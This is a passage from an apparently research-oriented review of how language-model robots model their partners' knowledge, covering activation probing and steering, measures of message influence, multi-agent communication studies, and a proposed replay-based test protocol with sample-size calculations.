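A causal model is useful in practice because it covers events nobody has listed. Suppose the humanoid walked through the laundry room during a power cut. A robot that models how seeing leads to knowing can infer that the humanoid probably missed the kettle there in the dark. A robot that follows the rule "partners know what is in rooms they have visited" will not mention it. This difference doesn't matter if a robot will be used only in conditions like those of the test, but knowing how it chooses its messages would help anyone who has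 to predict what it will do in other conditions.

Gurney and colleagues also distinguish theory of mind prompted by a question, such as "Where will Sally look?", from spontaneous theory of mind. BSM tests the spontaneous kind, but a score can show only that the robot behaved as if it had considered what its partner knows.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can look inside a language model if they have access to its weights. As the model processes text, its components produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from these numbers. A simple probe calculates

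P(statement is true) = σ( w · x + b )

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what was in the pitcher, then trained one set of probes to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would believe it.

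The researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes could decode the truth about the pitcher from many heads. Most of the probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, which doesn't mean that the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions:

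new activation = old activation + α × s × θ

The direction θ came from a probe and pointed towards "the character believes this, but it is false". The number s is how much activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. These are the shares of questions that two models answered correctly:

| Model and intervention | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions correct |
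|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The belief direction clearly affected both models' answers. It improved Mistral's answers overall, since the model got both versions of a story right almost twice as often. With DeepSeek, it mainly replaced one kind of error with another, because the model became more likely to say that characters were mistaken whether or not they were. Directions from the belief questions also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do.

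Information that a probe can read easily may be hard to change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to steer an agent's actions by changing a representation in the last few words of its reasoning. In one test, pushing towards the intended action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. The paper notes that the representation might still matter, because the tests covered only certain layers and directions, and no intervention was known to work on that model.

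### Swapping parts of the calculation

More recent experiments copy activations from a model's processing of one story into its processing of another to find out what each part of the model contributes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink.

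In one example, a story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". In a second story, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied activations from later layers of the model's run on the second story into its run on the first, the model answered "tea". When they copied activations from somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which is correct for neither story. The earlier layers apparently held a pointer to the first drink, which the model used to look up the first drink in the story it was reading.

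Prakash and colleagues also replaced the model's activations for a sentence about whether one character could see the other, using activations from a story in which the character could. When asked what the first character thought was in the other's container, the model answered "unknown" before the swap and named the drink after it. The wording of the story stayed the same, so this is close to a knowledge intervention inside the model.

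Steele and colleagues found something like Whiten's shared variable. A model can read what Anna believes in the text or infer it from what she saw. For each case, the researchers found a small set of activation patterns that controlled the model's answer. In models without instruction training, the patterns for one case had 74% to 97% as much control over the answer in the other. Models seem to form largely the same internal variable whether they are told a belief or have to infer it.

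However, that variable isn't specific to beliefs. Changing it altered answers about the cup's real colour roughly as much as answers about the colour Anna believed it was. A separate mechanism, active when the model reaches the question, determines whether it answers from Anna's point of view or from reality.

Sahin and colleagues extended the comparison to Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a copy of a list that stays the same when the original changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so `b` changes too. The copy preserves an earlier state, as Sally's outdated belief or an old photograph does. The researchers identified 22 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that mattered for false beliefs and steered them in directions taken from other tasks. Directions from photographs shifted the answers about beliefs 111% as much as directions from belief stories did, and directions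 from Python shifted them 75% as much. Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker, with belief directions having 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code.

This resembles the general processes that Heyes describes. Sahin and colleagues say it doesn't rule out additional mechanisms for beliefs, and their stories all had the same simple structure. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although later studies have questioned how specialized that region is.

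A general mechanism could still be enough for a robot. To decide whether to mention the kettle, the robot needs to represent that its partner's information differs from the state of the house. In practice, it doesn't matter if the same components also handle photographs and lists, as long as they track whose information is out of date. None of these experiments tested whether they can do so in a long interaction where both agents keep learning new things.

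These studies all used questions or sentences to complete, so they concern literal theory of mind. To find out whether a robot also uses a representation of its partner's knowledge when it writes messages, researchers could train a probe on its activations just before it writes, using the simulator's record of what the partner has seen. The examples would have to include recent finds that the partner already knows about and old ones that it doesn't. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect how recently the robot saw something.

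The researchers could then steer the activations towards "my partner has seen the kettle" while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the robot stopped mentioning the kettle but kept mentioning other new objects, that would show that its messages depend on that representation. If nothing changed, the researchers might have picked the wrong layer. This method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers could not use it on Claude or other models available only through a company's servers.

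## Do better-fitted messages make the team work better?

A robot can fit its messages closely to what its partner knows and still not help, because a message can change the result only if the partner receives it, believes it and uses it. BSM measures only what the robot says, whereas functional theory of mind is about results.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose a robot sends only true, useful messages. If its partner reads 95% of them in time, believes 80% of those and acts sensibly on 70% of the ones it believes, about 53% of the messages help (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70). The BSM score would be the same if every message helped.

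In the May 2026 experiment, receiving messages was probably not the weak point, because Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's system put each message into the partner's next prompt. In the failed kettle episode, for example, the humanoid received, believed and acted on a false claim.

### Informative and influential messages

In research on emergent communication, agents start without a shared language and may develop one during training. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling from positive listening in such agents. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour.

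BSM measures signaling. It is more demanding than most signaling measures because it compares a message with the partner's knowledge as well as the sender's, but it doesn't measure what the partner does next. As *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, a partner can ignore even a very informative message.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues hold everything else the listener sees fixed, swap the message, and check how the listener's next action changes. They call the result the causal influence of communication. For a single situation, it is

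influence = sum over all messages *m* and actions *a* of P(*m*) × P(*a* | *m*) × log₂( P(*a* | *m*) / P(*a*) )

P(*m*) is the probability that the sender sends message *m*, P(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener then does *a*, and P(*a*) is the listener's average probability of doing *a* across all messages.

Suppose the quadruped is equally likely to write that the kettle is in the laundry room or in the garage. If the humanoid goes to the named room 90% of the time and to the other room 10% of the time, the influence is 0.53 bits. The influence would be 1 bit if the humanoid always went to the named room and 0 bits if it ignored the message.

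This test complements the knowledge intervention, since it measures how the message affects the partner and not how the partner's knowledge affects the message.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to signal their next actions without learning to respond to each other's signals. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sent a symbol and then chose an action. Both agents could see the payoffs, which changed every round. The agents came to send symbols that predicted their own next actions. But in 89% of games with two possible actions, and in over 97% of games with four or eight, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent.

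The researchers then trained new pairs while replacing every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. The agents' original symbols still predicted their actions about as well as before, although their partners never received them. Symbols and actions were linked because one neural network produced both, and the link almost disappeared when the agents used separate networks.

A language-model robot also uses the same network to produce its messages and actions, so its messages can reflect what it has seen or plans to do even if no teammate acts on them.

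Lowe and colleagues recommend testing for listening by training one set of agents with the channel and another without it, then comparing how well the teams do. They warn against switching the channel off after training, because the unfamiliar input alone may make a network fail. For language models not trained on the task, swapping one message for another of the same form avoids much of this problem.

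The robots in the household experiment probably acted on each other's messages, since they clashed far less once they could talk, although the different prompt may have contributed. They also completed fewer tasks, so messages that change a robot's behavior do not necessarily help the team.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measures both directions of influence. It compares a model's answers with and without a message from another model. Adding up its results on four sets of questions, 630 questions in all, gives these totals for four of the receiving models:

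| Receiving model | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43 of 361 | 74 of 269 | +31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 of 388 | 72 of 242 | +22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 of 455 | 27 of 175 | −49 |
| GLM-5 | 54 of 483 | 12 of 147 | −42 |

The messages influenced all four models, but on balance they helped only the two that had done worse on their own. A model that is usually right has more correct answers that a message can change to wrong ones, as happened to the humanoid in the kettle episode.

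### Enough information, the right information, and using it

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three things a team needs: messages that contain enough information to settle the question (sufficiency), a sender that picks out the relevant facts (selection), and a receiver that uses them correctly (utilization). The tasks have exact answers, and Chu and Shen recorded which facts reached the agent that made the final decision, so they could often tell which of the three had failed.

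Whether a message is sufficient depends on its form. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Neither agent learns anything from the other's estimate, but they can determine whether the connectors match if they share the types. In a fuller version with capacities and temperatures, the best way of combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the facts gave all 60.

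In other tasks, estimates are enough without the original readings. For example, if a machine had a 50% chance of being faulty beforehand and three independent sensors each indicate a 70% chance, the combined probability is 93%.

To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual with 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not. Another agent knew which code had come up. The messages could contain at most 64 tokens in total, too few for the whole manual in its ordinary format. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model:

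| What the agents sent | Limit on messages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| As many entries as would fit, without asking | 64 tokens | 74 of 100 |
| Entries the model chose, without asking | 64 tokens | 69 of 100 |
| The code, then the entry for it | 64 tokens | 100 of 100 |
| A whole small manual in a compact code | 64 tokens | 50 of 50 |
| A whole 1,024-entry manual in a compact code | 256 tokens | 22 of 25 |
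| The same, with more room for the reader to reason | 256 tokens | 25 of 25 |

Without asking, the agent with the manual could send only about seven entries. The right one was among them in 29 of 100 cases, and the reader had to guess in the rest. When both agents could see the code from the start, the team got everything right with or without asking.

A version of BSM that scored facts would not capture the difference between 74 and 100. Every entry in the manual is new to the other agent, so the base rate is 1 and any selection of entries scores zero. The question that makes the perfect answer possible also scores zero, because the agent with the manual already knows all the codes.

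The usefulness-weighted score does better here. When only one of 16 entries matters, the base rate is 1/16. Sending just that entry scores +0.94, and sending it with six others scores +0.08.

Neither score would detect the misreadings of the largest manual. The reader received the complete message in all 25 cases, so its three mistakes came from failing to use the message correctly. It made none of them when it had eight times as much room to reason. With only 25 manuals, the exact error rate is uncertain, but a complete message doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

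Asking first also takes more computation. With a 64-token limit, it required three model calls instead of one, and the models processed about 2.6 times as many tokens overall, even though the messages were shorter (about 28 tokens per case, compared with 61 for sending entries without asking). A robot that needs several seconds for each call might do better to send a slightly longer message without asking.

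Some models also fail to ask. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the other agent just sent what would fit. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader. The problem was therefore what it sent rather than how it read, which the final answers alone would not have shown.

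### How much to believe

The agents in these lookups could trust their messages because a program copied the facts into them. But a household robot has to decide how much to trust a report. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents state their confidence.

In one simplified task, two agents hold alternate pieces of evidence and take turns to speak. If they say only which action they favour, every message repeats the first speaker's choice, because no later piece of evidence is strong enough on its own to change it. The later evidence is never shared, and in an example with three pieces of evidence, the pair makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, each message reflects all the evidence so far, and the last speaker makes the best possible choice.

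This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, actions an agent gives a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. When pairs of language models wrote their own probabilities in a shared maze task, they often did no better than when they named only an action. Performance improved consistently after the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often such reports had been right.

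A household robot could keep similar records. If reports that a partner calls 90% certain prove true only half the time, the robot should check the next one. BSM gives a confident false belief and a careful estimate the same score if they mention the same objects.

### Perfect information without dialogue

Szlatincsán and colleagues removed the problems of receiving and believing altogether in their October 2026 study of robots that could not write to each other. They could switch three aids on or off separately:

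- seeing the partner's state, such as "Picking apple_0", while both robots were in the same room;
- exchanging everything the two robots knew about objects when they shared a room;
- predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own.

They tried all eight combinations with four models. The exchange was free of errors, so any information that failed to help must have failed at the stage of use. These are the results without prediction:

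| Aids switched on | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% (4,214 steps) | 76.0% (3,056) | 80.4% (4,118) | 82.3% (3,857) |
| Exchange of object knowledge | 54.3% (4,914) | 76.9% (3,041) | 79.9% (3,081) | 82.2% (2,951) |
| Seeing the partner's state | 58.8% (4,022) | 76.2% (3,425) | 81.2% (3,193) | 83.6% (3,112) |
| Both | 62.3% (3,781) | 77.5% (3,095) | 81.1% (2,911) | 82.4% (2,794) |

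(Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the average length of an episode.)

The exchange shortened Gemini's and DeepSeek's episodes by about a quarter but didn't improve their success rates, so measuring only success would miss the benefit.

BSM would also not capture this benefit. The exchange passes on everything a robot knows about objects, including what its partner already knows. A robot that did the same in a message would score zero, like the sender that listed all ten objects in the earlier example. Being selective brings little advantage when communication uses no resources and contains no mistakes, but it matters more when messages use up turns or crowd the partner's prompt.

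Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted work for all four models. For Gemini, the share of unnecessary actions fell from 44.3% to 33.0%, and for DeepSeek from 38.2% to 28.1%. A robot that said "I'm picking up the apple" to a partner in the same room would pass on similar information. That message would usually have a BSM of zero or below, since the partner can see the apple too. (This aid also gave each robot its partner's current view of the room, so some of the benefit may have come from that.)

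Llama-3.1-8B did worst with the exchange alone but best when it could also see what its partner was doing. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model couldn't tell why its record of the house had changed. A message that says who moved the kettle might therefore help such a model more than one that gives only the kettle's new location.

To test how much complete information could help, Szlatincsán and colleagues also gave pairs of Llama robots the true state of the whole house at all times. Episodes became 43% shorter, but the 70B model completed 76.9% of the tasks, about the same as before, and 86% of its unnecessary work remained. Most of that waste therefore came from poor coordination, which better reports about objects would not fix.

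### Thinking about the partner more and doing worse

The third aid, prediction, lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. If prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times.

When instructed to predict, the robots mentioned their partner in 55% to 100% of their written reasoning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without the instruction. This increase did not raise success. Without the instruction, the models that mentioned their partner more were also more successful, but four models are too few to say much about that pattern.

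Predicting a partner's actions is a test of literal theory of mind, and the robots were not very good at it. When Szlatincsán and colleagues counted only the partner's next action, excluding the one already under way, even the best model predicted the right type of action only about 35% of the time. A robot that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a plate may leave the plate where it is. The researchers suggest this kind of premature commitment as an explanation for the failures. This fits the finding that unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the robots' main problem was not getting in each other's way.

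DeepSeek's results are also consistent with this. As its robots received more information about their partners, they predicted more accurately and the loss of success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Llama's results did not show this pattern. The prediction prompt was also longer and listed the partner's possible actions, so predicting may not have caused the whole loss.

The same thing could happen to BSM. A prompt that told robots to mention only things their partner hadn't seen might well raise the score, but showing whether the team worked any better would take a separate measurement.

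### Has anyone compared message scores with team results?

No published study seems to have correlated BSM with task success. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give overall BSM scores for only two conditions. The costed channel had both the higher score and the higher success rate, but two conditions are too few to establish a correlation, and the channels also differed in other ways. Silent pairs had the highest success rate but have no BSM score.

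Individual episodes show that messages can help. In the pineapple task, the pair that talked met all the conditions, while the silent pair met a third of them. The paper doesn't publish BSM scores for each episode, so readers can't calculate whether the scores correlate with team performance.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. A stuck pair tends to repeat itself, which lowers its BSM score, and it also tends to fail. Low scores would then correlate with failure even if the repeated messages did no harm.

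*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports the closest published comparison. Three language models, called directors, each saw one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They had 20 turns to guide a fourth model, the builder, which could place or remove one block per turn. The builder was always GPT-4o mini, and it chose from a short list of moves that were all correct.

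Another model graded the directors' messages for "mind modeling". A message got a high grade if it added something new, used what only that director could see, and acknowledged disagreements with the others. This is close to what BSM is meant to measure. The seven proprietary models averaged 0.642 for mind modeling and the eight open models averaged 0.502. Yet teams with proprietary directors made less progress, 0.387 compared with 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1.

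Directors that made more use of their own view asked the builder to remove blocks more often than necessary. Each removal used up a turn, and three directors could each ask for a different block to be removed. How often teams removed too many blocks accounted for 61% of the variation in progress between models. Once Nath and colleagues controlled for these excess removals, the link between directors' use of their own view and slow progress was no longer significant. With only 15 models, that test could easily have missed a remaining link.

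This doesn't show that well-fitted messages are harmful. Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary model, had the best team. But a message can be good on its own and still make the team's job harder when it arrives with two others. A grade for whether the directors' combined messages were sufficient for a correct move did separate successful turns from unsuccessful ones. GPT-4o mini did the grading, and no person checked it.

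Training experiments can provide stronger evidence because they change how agents communicate and then measure the result. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained three small models on a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team has to pick the best option. The value of a message is the drop in the team's surprisal:

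surprisal = −( log₂ P₁ + log₂ P₂ + … + log₂ Pₙ )

Pᵢ is the probability that agent *i* should give to the correct option, based on what it has seen and heard. A message that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners is worth two bits, but it is worth nothing if they already know the rating. Unlike BSM, the reward depends on the task as well as on the listeners' knowledge. The agents also earned rewards for asking useful questions and for using what they heard.

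Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven other tasks, including HiddenBench. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original game with rewards only for the team's final result. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded only for the result | Rewarded for information and its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
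| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

All three models improved on every task, though some gains were tiny. On HiddenBench, they disclosed more of their private facts. Across three of the tasks, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, while repetition stayed about as common as before.

This is the best evidence so far that messages fitted to the listener can help a team. But the training rewarded sending and using information together, so some of the improvement may have come from listeners using messages better.

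Jian plans a more direct comparison, using robots, of three approaches with the same budget: choosing messages for a particular recipient, telling everyone everything, and always asking.

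## How could a stronger test be built?

A stronger test would replay one moment of a task, changing only whether the partner knows one useful fact (a knowledge intervention), and count how often the sender passes the fact on. No published experiment with language-model robots seems to do this, so the protocol described here combines parts of existing designs.

### The closest existing test

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used a text game with much the same logic. The text places the model in a room with other players, who move objects between a bag, a box and a basket and sometimes leave. It then states that the model's teammate will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns the team a point. The model can tell its teammate the answer for a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty.

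In one task, the teammate either stayed in the room or left and missed a change. In a harder task, the teammate always left, but its belief was out of date only half the time. A model that told anyone who had left would score 100% on the easier task and 50% on the harder one. A group of models that had to answer without reasoning first averaged 89% and 64%, so they may have relied partly on this rule. Assuming they always either told the teammate or passed, they were 79 percentage points more likely to tell a mistaken teammate than a correct one in the easier task, and 29 points more likely in the harder one. The best models got nearly everything right when they could reason first.

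The game makes the task easier for the model because a narrator lists every relevant event, names the container that matters and offers a fixed set of actions. A robot has to identify the relevant events and objects itself during a task and compose its own messages.

### Freezing the episode

Nearly all the information available to a language-model robot at a given moment is in its prompt. In the set-up by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, a researcher could save the prompt just before the robot has a chance to write, edit the lines that show what its partner has seen, and submit each version many times. Each repeat would take only a few model calls.

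The prompt also includes the robot's own past thoughts, which can contradict an edited history. For example, the robot may have already written that the humanoid hasn't seen the kettle, when in the edited history the humanoid has. It is safer to script the history up to the frozen moment and leave out the robot's earlier thoughts.

Jian plans a similar replay with robots. The simulator saves the state just after one robot drops an object. A teammate then makes its next decision twice, once after updating its beliefs with a report of the drop and once without. Jian's replay tests how a robot uses a message it receives, while the protocol here tests how a robot chooses which message to send.

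*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays decisions in text games, changing only one block of text and its displayed speaker. In one version, the block is a fixed dummy message that keeps the format of a real message from the partner but removes the content. A robot test should likewise keep the lines about the partner the same length and layout in every version.

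### Changing what the partner knows

Suppose the quadruped and the humanoid have to make tea. A scripted resident carries the kettle from the kitchen counter to a shelf in the laundry room. The quadruped watches from the hall, where it can see into the rooms and sees the humanoid come and go. The humanoid visits the laundry room and the bedroom once each in every version, but the order varies:

| Had the humanoid seen the kettle on the counter? | Where was it when the kettle arrived on the shelf? | What does it believe now? |
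|---|---|---|
| No | Laundry room | The kettle is in the laundry room |
| No | Bedroom | It doesn't know where the kettle is |
| Yes | Laundry room | The kettle is in the laundry room |
| Yes | Bedroom | The kettle is still on the counter |

An ignorant humanoid has visited the same rooms as an informed one that never saw the kettle on the counter, and in both cases the quadruped has seen the same events, but in a different order. The same is true of a misinformed humanoid and an informed one that did see the kettle on the counter. Tauzin and colleagues used the same method with infants by having the toys swapped either before or after the experimenter left.

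At the frozen moment, the humanoid is standing still in the hall. It must not have started to search or gone back to the kitchen, where it would notice the empty counter.

In at least some scenes, the evidence should come from what the quadruped sees, not from the conversation. *Mind or Message?* found that agents relied heavily on the shared transcript, so a sender could do well by using clues from the conversation and still miss what its partner learns by looking.

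Messages also need a suitable cost. If *q* is the probability that the partner lacks the fact, a message is worth sending when

*q* × steps saved > steps the message uses

If a message uses one step and could save ten, a sensible sender should speak whenever *q* is above 0.1. It would then tell many partners that probably know already, so a small difference between versions would be weak evidence about its partner model. In Ackerman's game, a correct answer is worth twice what the sender gives up by telling, so the sender should speak only when the teammate is more likely than not to be wrong.

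### Scoring the difference

A message conveys the fact if it would let the partner find the kettle. For example, "It's with the washing machine" counts, but "I'll get the kettle" does not. The researcher should set a time limit in advance, such as the sender's next three turns, and count silence as not conveying the fact.

For each scene *i*, write uᵢ for the share of runs in which the sender conveys the fact to a partner that lacks it, and kᵢ for the share when the partner already has it. With *N* scenes, the estimate is

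effect = [ (u₁ − k₁) + (u₂ − k₂) + … + (u_N − k_N) ] / N

The researcher would calculate the effect separately for ignorant and misinformed partners. An effect of 1 means the sender always tells partners that need the fact and never tells the others. Zero means it tells both groups equally often, and a negative value means it more often tells partners that already know the fact.

A guess can look like a report, especially with robots that often name things nobody has seen. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured guessing by giving every scene a twin with a different hidden fact. In the kettle test, the kettle would be in the laundry room in one twin and in the garage in the other. The researcher would subtract the rate at which the sender names the other twin's location from the rate at which it names the true one, which leaves only the mentions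 that depend on where the kettle is.

The effect considers only whether the sender conveys one fact. A more general measure is how much information the whole message carries about the partner's knowledge once the sender's own view of the house and task is fixed:

I(M; K | S) = average over scenes of the sum over *m* and *k* of P(*k*) × P(*m* | *k*, *s*) × log₂( P(*m* | *k*, *s*) / P(*m* | *s*) )

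M is the message, K is what the partner knows, and S is the sender's view, excluding its evidence about the partner. This measure is the sender's counterpart to the influence measure that Lowe and colleagues use for listeners. It would detect a robot that always mentions the kettle but adds directions only for a partner that needs them.

If a sender conveys the fact to 50% of ignorant partners and 35% of informed ones, and both kinds are equally common, the effect is 0.15 and the information is 0.017 bits. This assumes that the rates are the same in every scene and that nothing counts except whether the sender conveys the fact.

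The simple difference is a better main score than the information measure, which has two drawbacks. A sender that tells only partners that already know would score a full bit, the same as a perfect sender. Chance differences also push the estimate up. With 334 runs and ten kinds of message, they would add about 0.02 bits on average, more than the 0.017 bits in the example.

### How many runs does it take?

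To detect a difference between 50% and 35% with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm (version of the experiment) needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 167 runs

80% power means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The formula assumes that each of the 334 runs uses a different scene.

Pairing, which means using the same scenes in both arms, lowers this number because some scenes invite a message whoever the partner is. Repeating each version also helps, because a language model's answer varies from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a scene:

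N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ²ᵤ/R + σ²ₖ/R ) / effect²

*N* is the number of scenes and *R* is the number of runs of each version. ω² is how much the true effect varies between scenes, and the two σ² terms are how much the outcome varies between runs of the same version. Suppose ω² is 0.04 and the σ² terms are 0.17 and 0.15, which is plausible for the rates in the example:

| Design | Scenes | Runs in total |
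|---|---|---|
| Different scenes in each arm, one run each | 334 | 334 |
| Same scenes in both arms, one run of each version | 126 | 252 |
| Same scenes, five runs of each version | 37 | 370 |
| Same scenes, ten runs of each version | 26 | 520 |

Running each version of a scene several times reduces the number of scenes needed but increases the total number of runs. This is worthwhile if scenes are hard to build and model calls are cheap. Jian plans at least 50 matched scenes for each main comparison. On these assumptions, 50 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 with four runs of each version.

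Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually matters more than variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models' results by question and averaging repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

However, repeated runs cannot replace a variety of scenes. Running each version of ten scenes 17 times would give 170 runs per arm, but the test could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.21 or more. Scenes set in the same house may also give similar results. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading test, these were three times as large as the usual ones. He also advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to get steadier answers, because this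 changes the behaviour under study.

For small experiments, the formula is only a planning guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars can be far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 26 or 37 scenes, a permutation test would be safer. It repeatedly swaps the labels "knows" and "doesn't know" at random within scenes and checks how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

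Showing that a sender ignores its partner takes far more data than detecting an effect of 0.15. With the same power and different scenes in each arm, a researcher would need about 1,700 runs per arm to show that the effect is within 0.05 of zero. A non-significant result from 167 runs would not show this.

### Control senders

Before testing a language model, the researcher should run the test on a few scripted senders whose methods are known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method with similar checks, including comparisons that should show no difference, known positive cases, and limits set in advance for what counts as no effect.

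These are the effects that different senders should show:

| Scripted sender | Useful fact | Irrelevant fact | Partner finds out later | Unfamiliar cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names objects at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the last things it saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells anyone who was out of the room | Positive | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Tells its partner anything new | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
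| Has a full model of its partner's knowledge and needs | Positive | 0 | Positive | Positive |

If the random sender or the last-seen reporter gets a clearly positive score, something other than the partner's knowledge must differ between the versions. If the sender with a full partner model scores near zero, the cues are too weak, sending messages is penalized too heavily, or the scoring program misses good messages. The full model's score also shows how large an effect is possible. An effect of 0.15 is modest if the full model reaches 0.90, but respectable if the evidence is so ambiguous that the full model reaches only 0.20.

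### Control conditions

The irrelevant fact might be the location of a vase, which nobody needs to know to make tea. As with the kettle, the researcher changes whether the partner has seen the vase, but the sender shouldn't mention it in either case. Similarly, in *MindHelper* (2026), a test of household assistants, the robot should stay silent about a person's false belief unless that belief blocks the person's task. A sender that reports the vase's location to partners that haven't seen it tracks their knowledge but not their needs, like the goal-agnostic assistant in the GOMA study.

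In another condition, the partner's knowledge changes during the task. The humanoid is in the bedroom when the kettle is moved, but later walks past the laundry room and sees the kettle there while the quadruped watches. In the matching version, the humanoid walks past a different room. A quadruped that labelled its partner "ignorant" at the start, or that tells anyone who missed the move, will treat the two versions alike. Ackerman's results suggest that such updates are hard. Models scored lower on scenarios with more changes in what players knew, whereas extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect on models that answered without reasoning.

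A stronger test would also freeze each episode at several points. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses a similar measure for agents that develop their own signals. It measures how much more often a sender speaks after a forced mismatch with its partner than in an undisturbed run. The increase was 0.36, 0.16 or 0.03, depending on when the mismatch occurred, so a test at only one of these moments could have been very misleading.

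Unfamiliar cues make it harder to rely on rules learned in training. For example, the instructions might say that the humanoid's camera records only while a blue light is on. In both versions of a scene, the humanoid is in the laundry room facing the kettle, but the light is on in only one. In half of the scenes, the instructions reverse the light's meaning, so a general association between lights and seeing doesn't help. A positive effect would show that the sender can use a newly explained cue. It would not rule out every shortcut, since the model might apply the instruction as a rule without representing what its partner knows in any richer way.

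A robot test should use several kinds of cue, because a model can handle one kind correctly and fail on another. Zhang had models speak as characters who could not have perceived certain facts that were in the model's prompt. Mistral-Small-24B almost never gave away speech in a language its character didn't understand, but it usually repeated speech its character couldn't hear. Changing only the layout of the scene description also affected results. Gemma-4-31B gave away none of the unheard speech in one format, but in another it did so 62 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. On a new set of scenes, the same change raised that figure from 0 to 96 points. A robot test should therefore also present the same events in at least two formats.

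Researchers can run a check that takes less work, using existing logs. They take a robot's messages and recalculate its BSM score as if it had been talking to a robot from another run in the same house. If the score barely changes, the messages weren't tailored to the actual partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) used similar artificial pairs for a picture-description game. Language models reused each other's words about as much in the artificial pairs as in the real ones, whereas people developed wording specific to their partner. This check works best when the two partners have explored different parts of the house.

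### What to report beside the score

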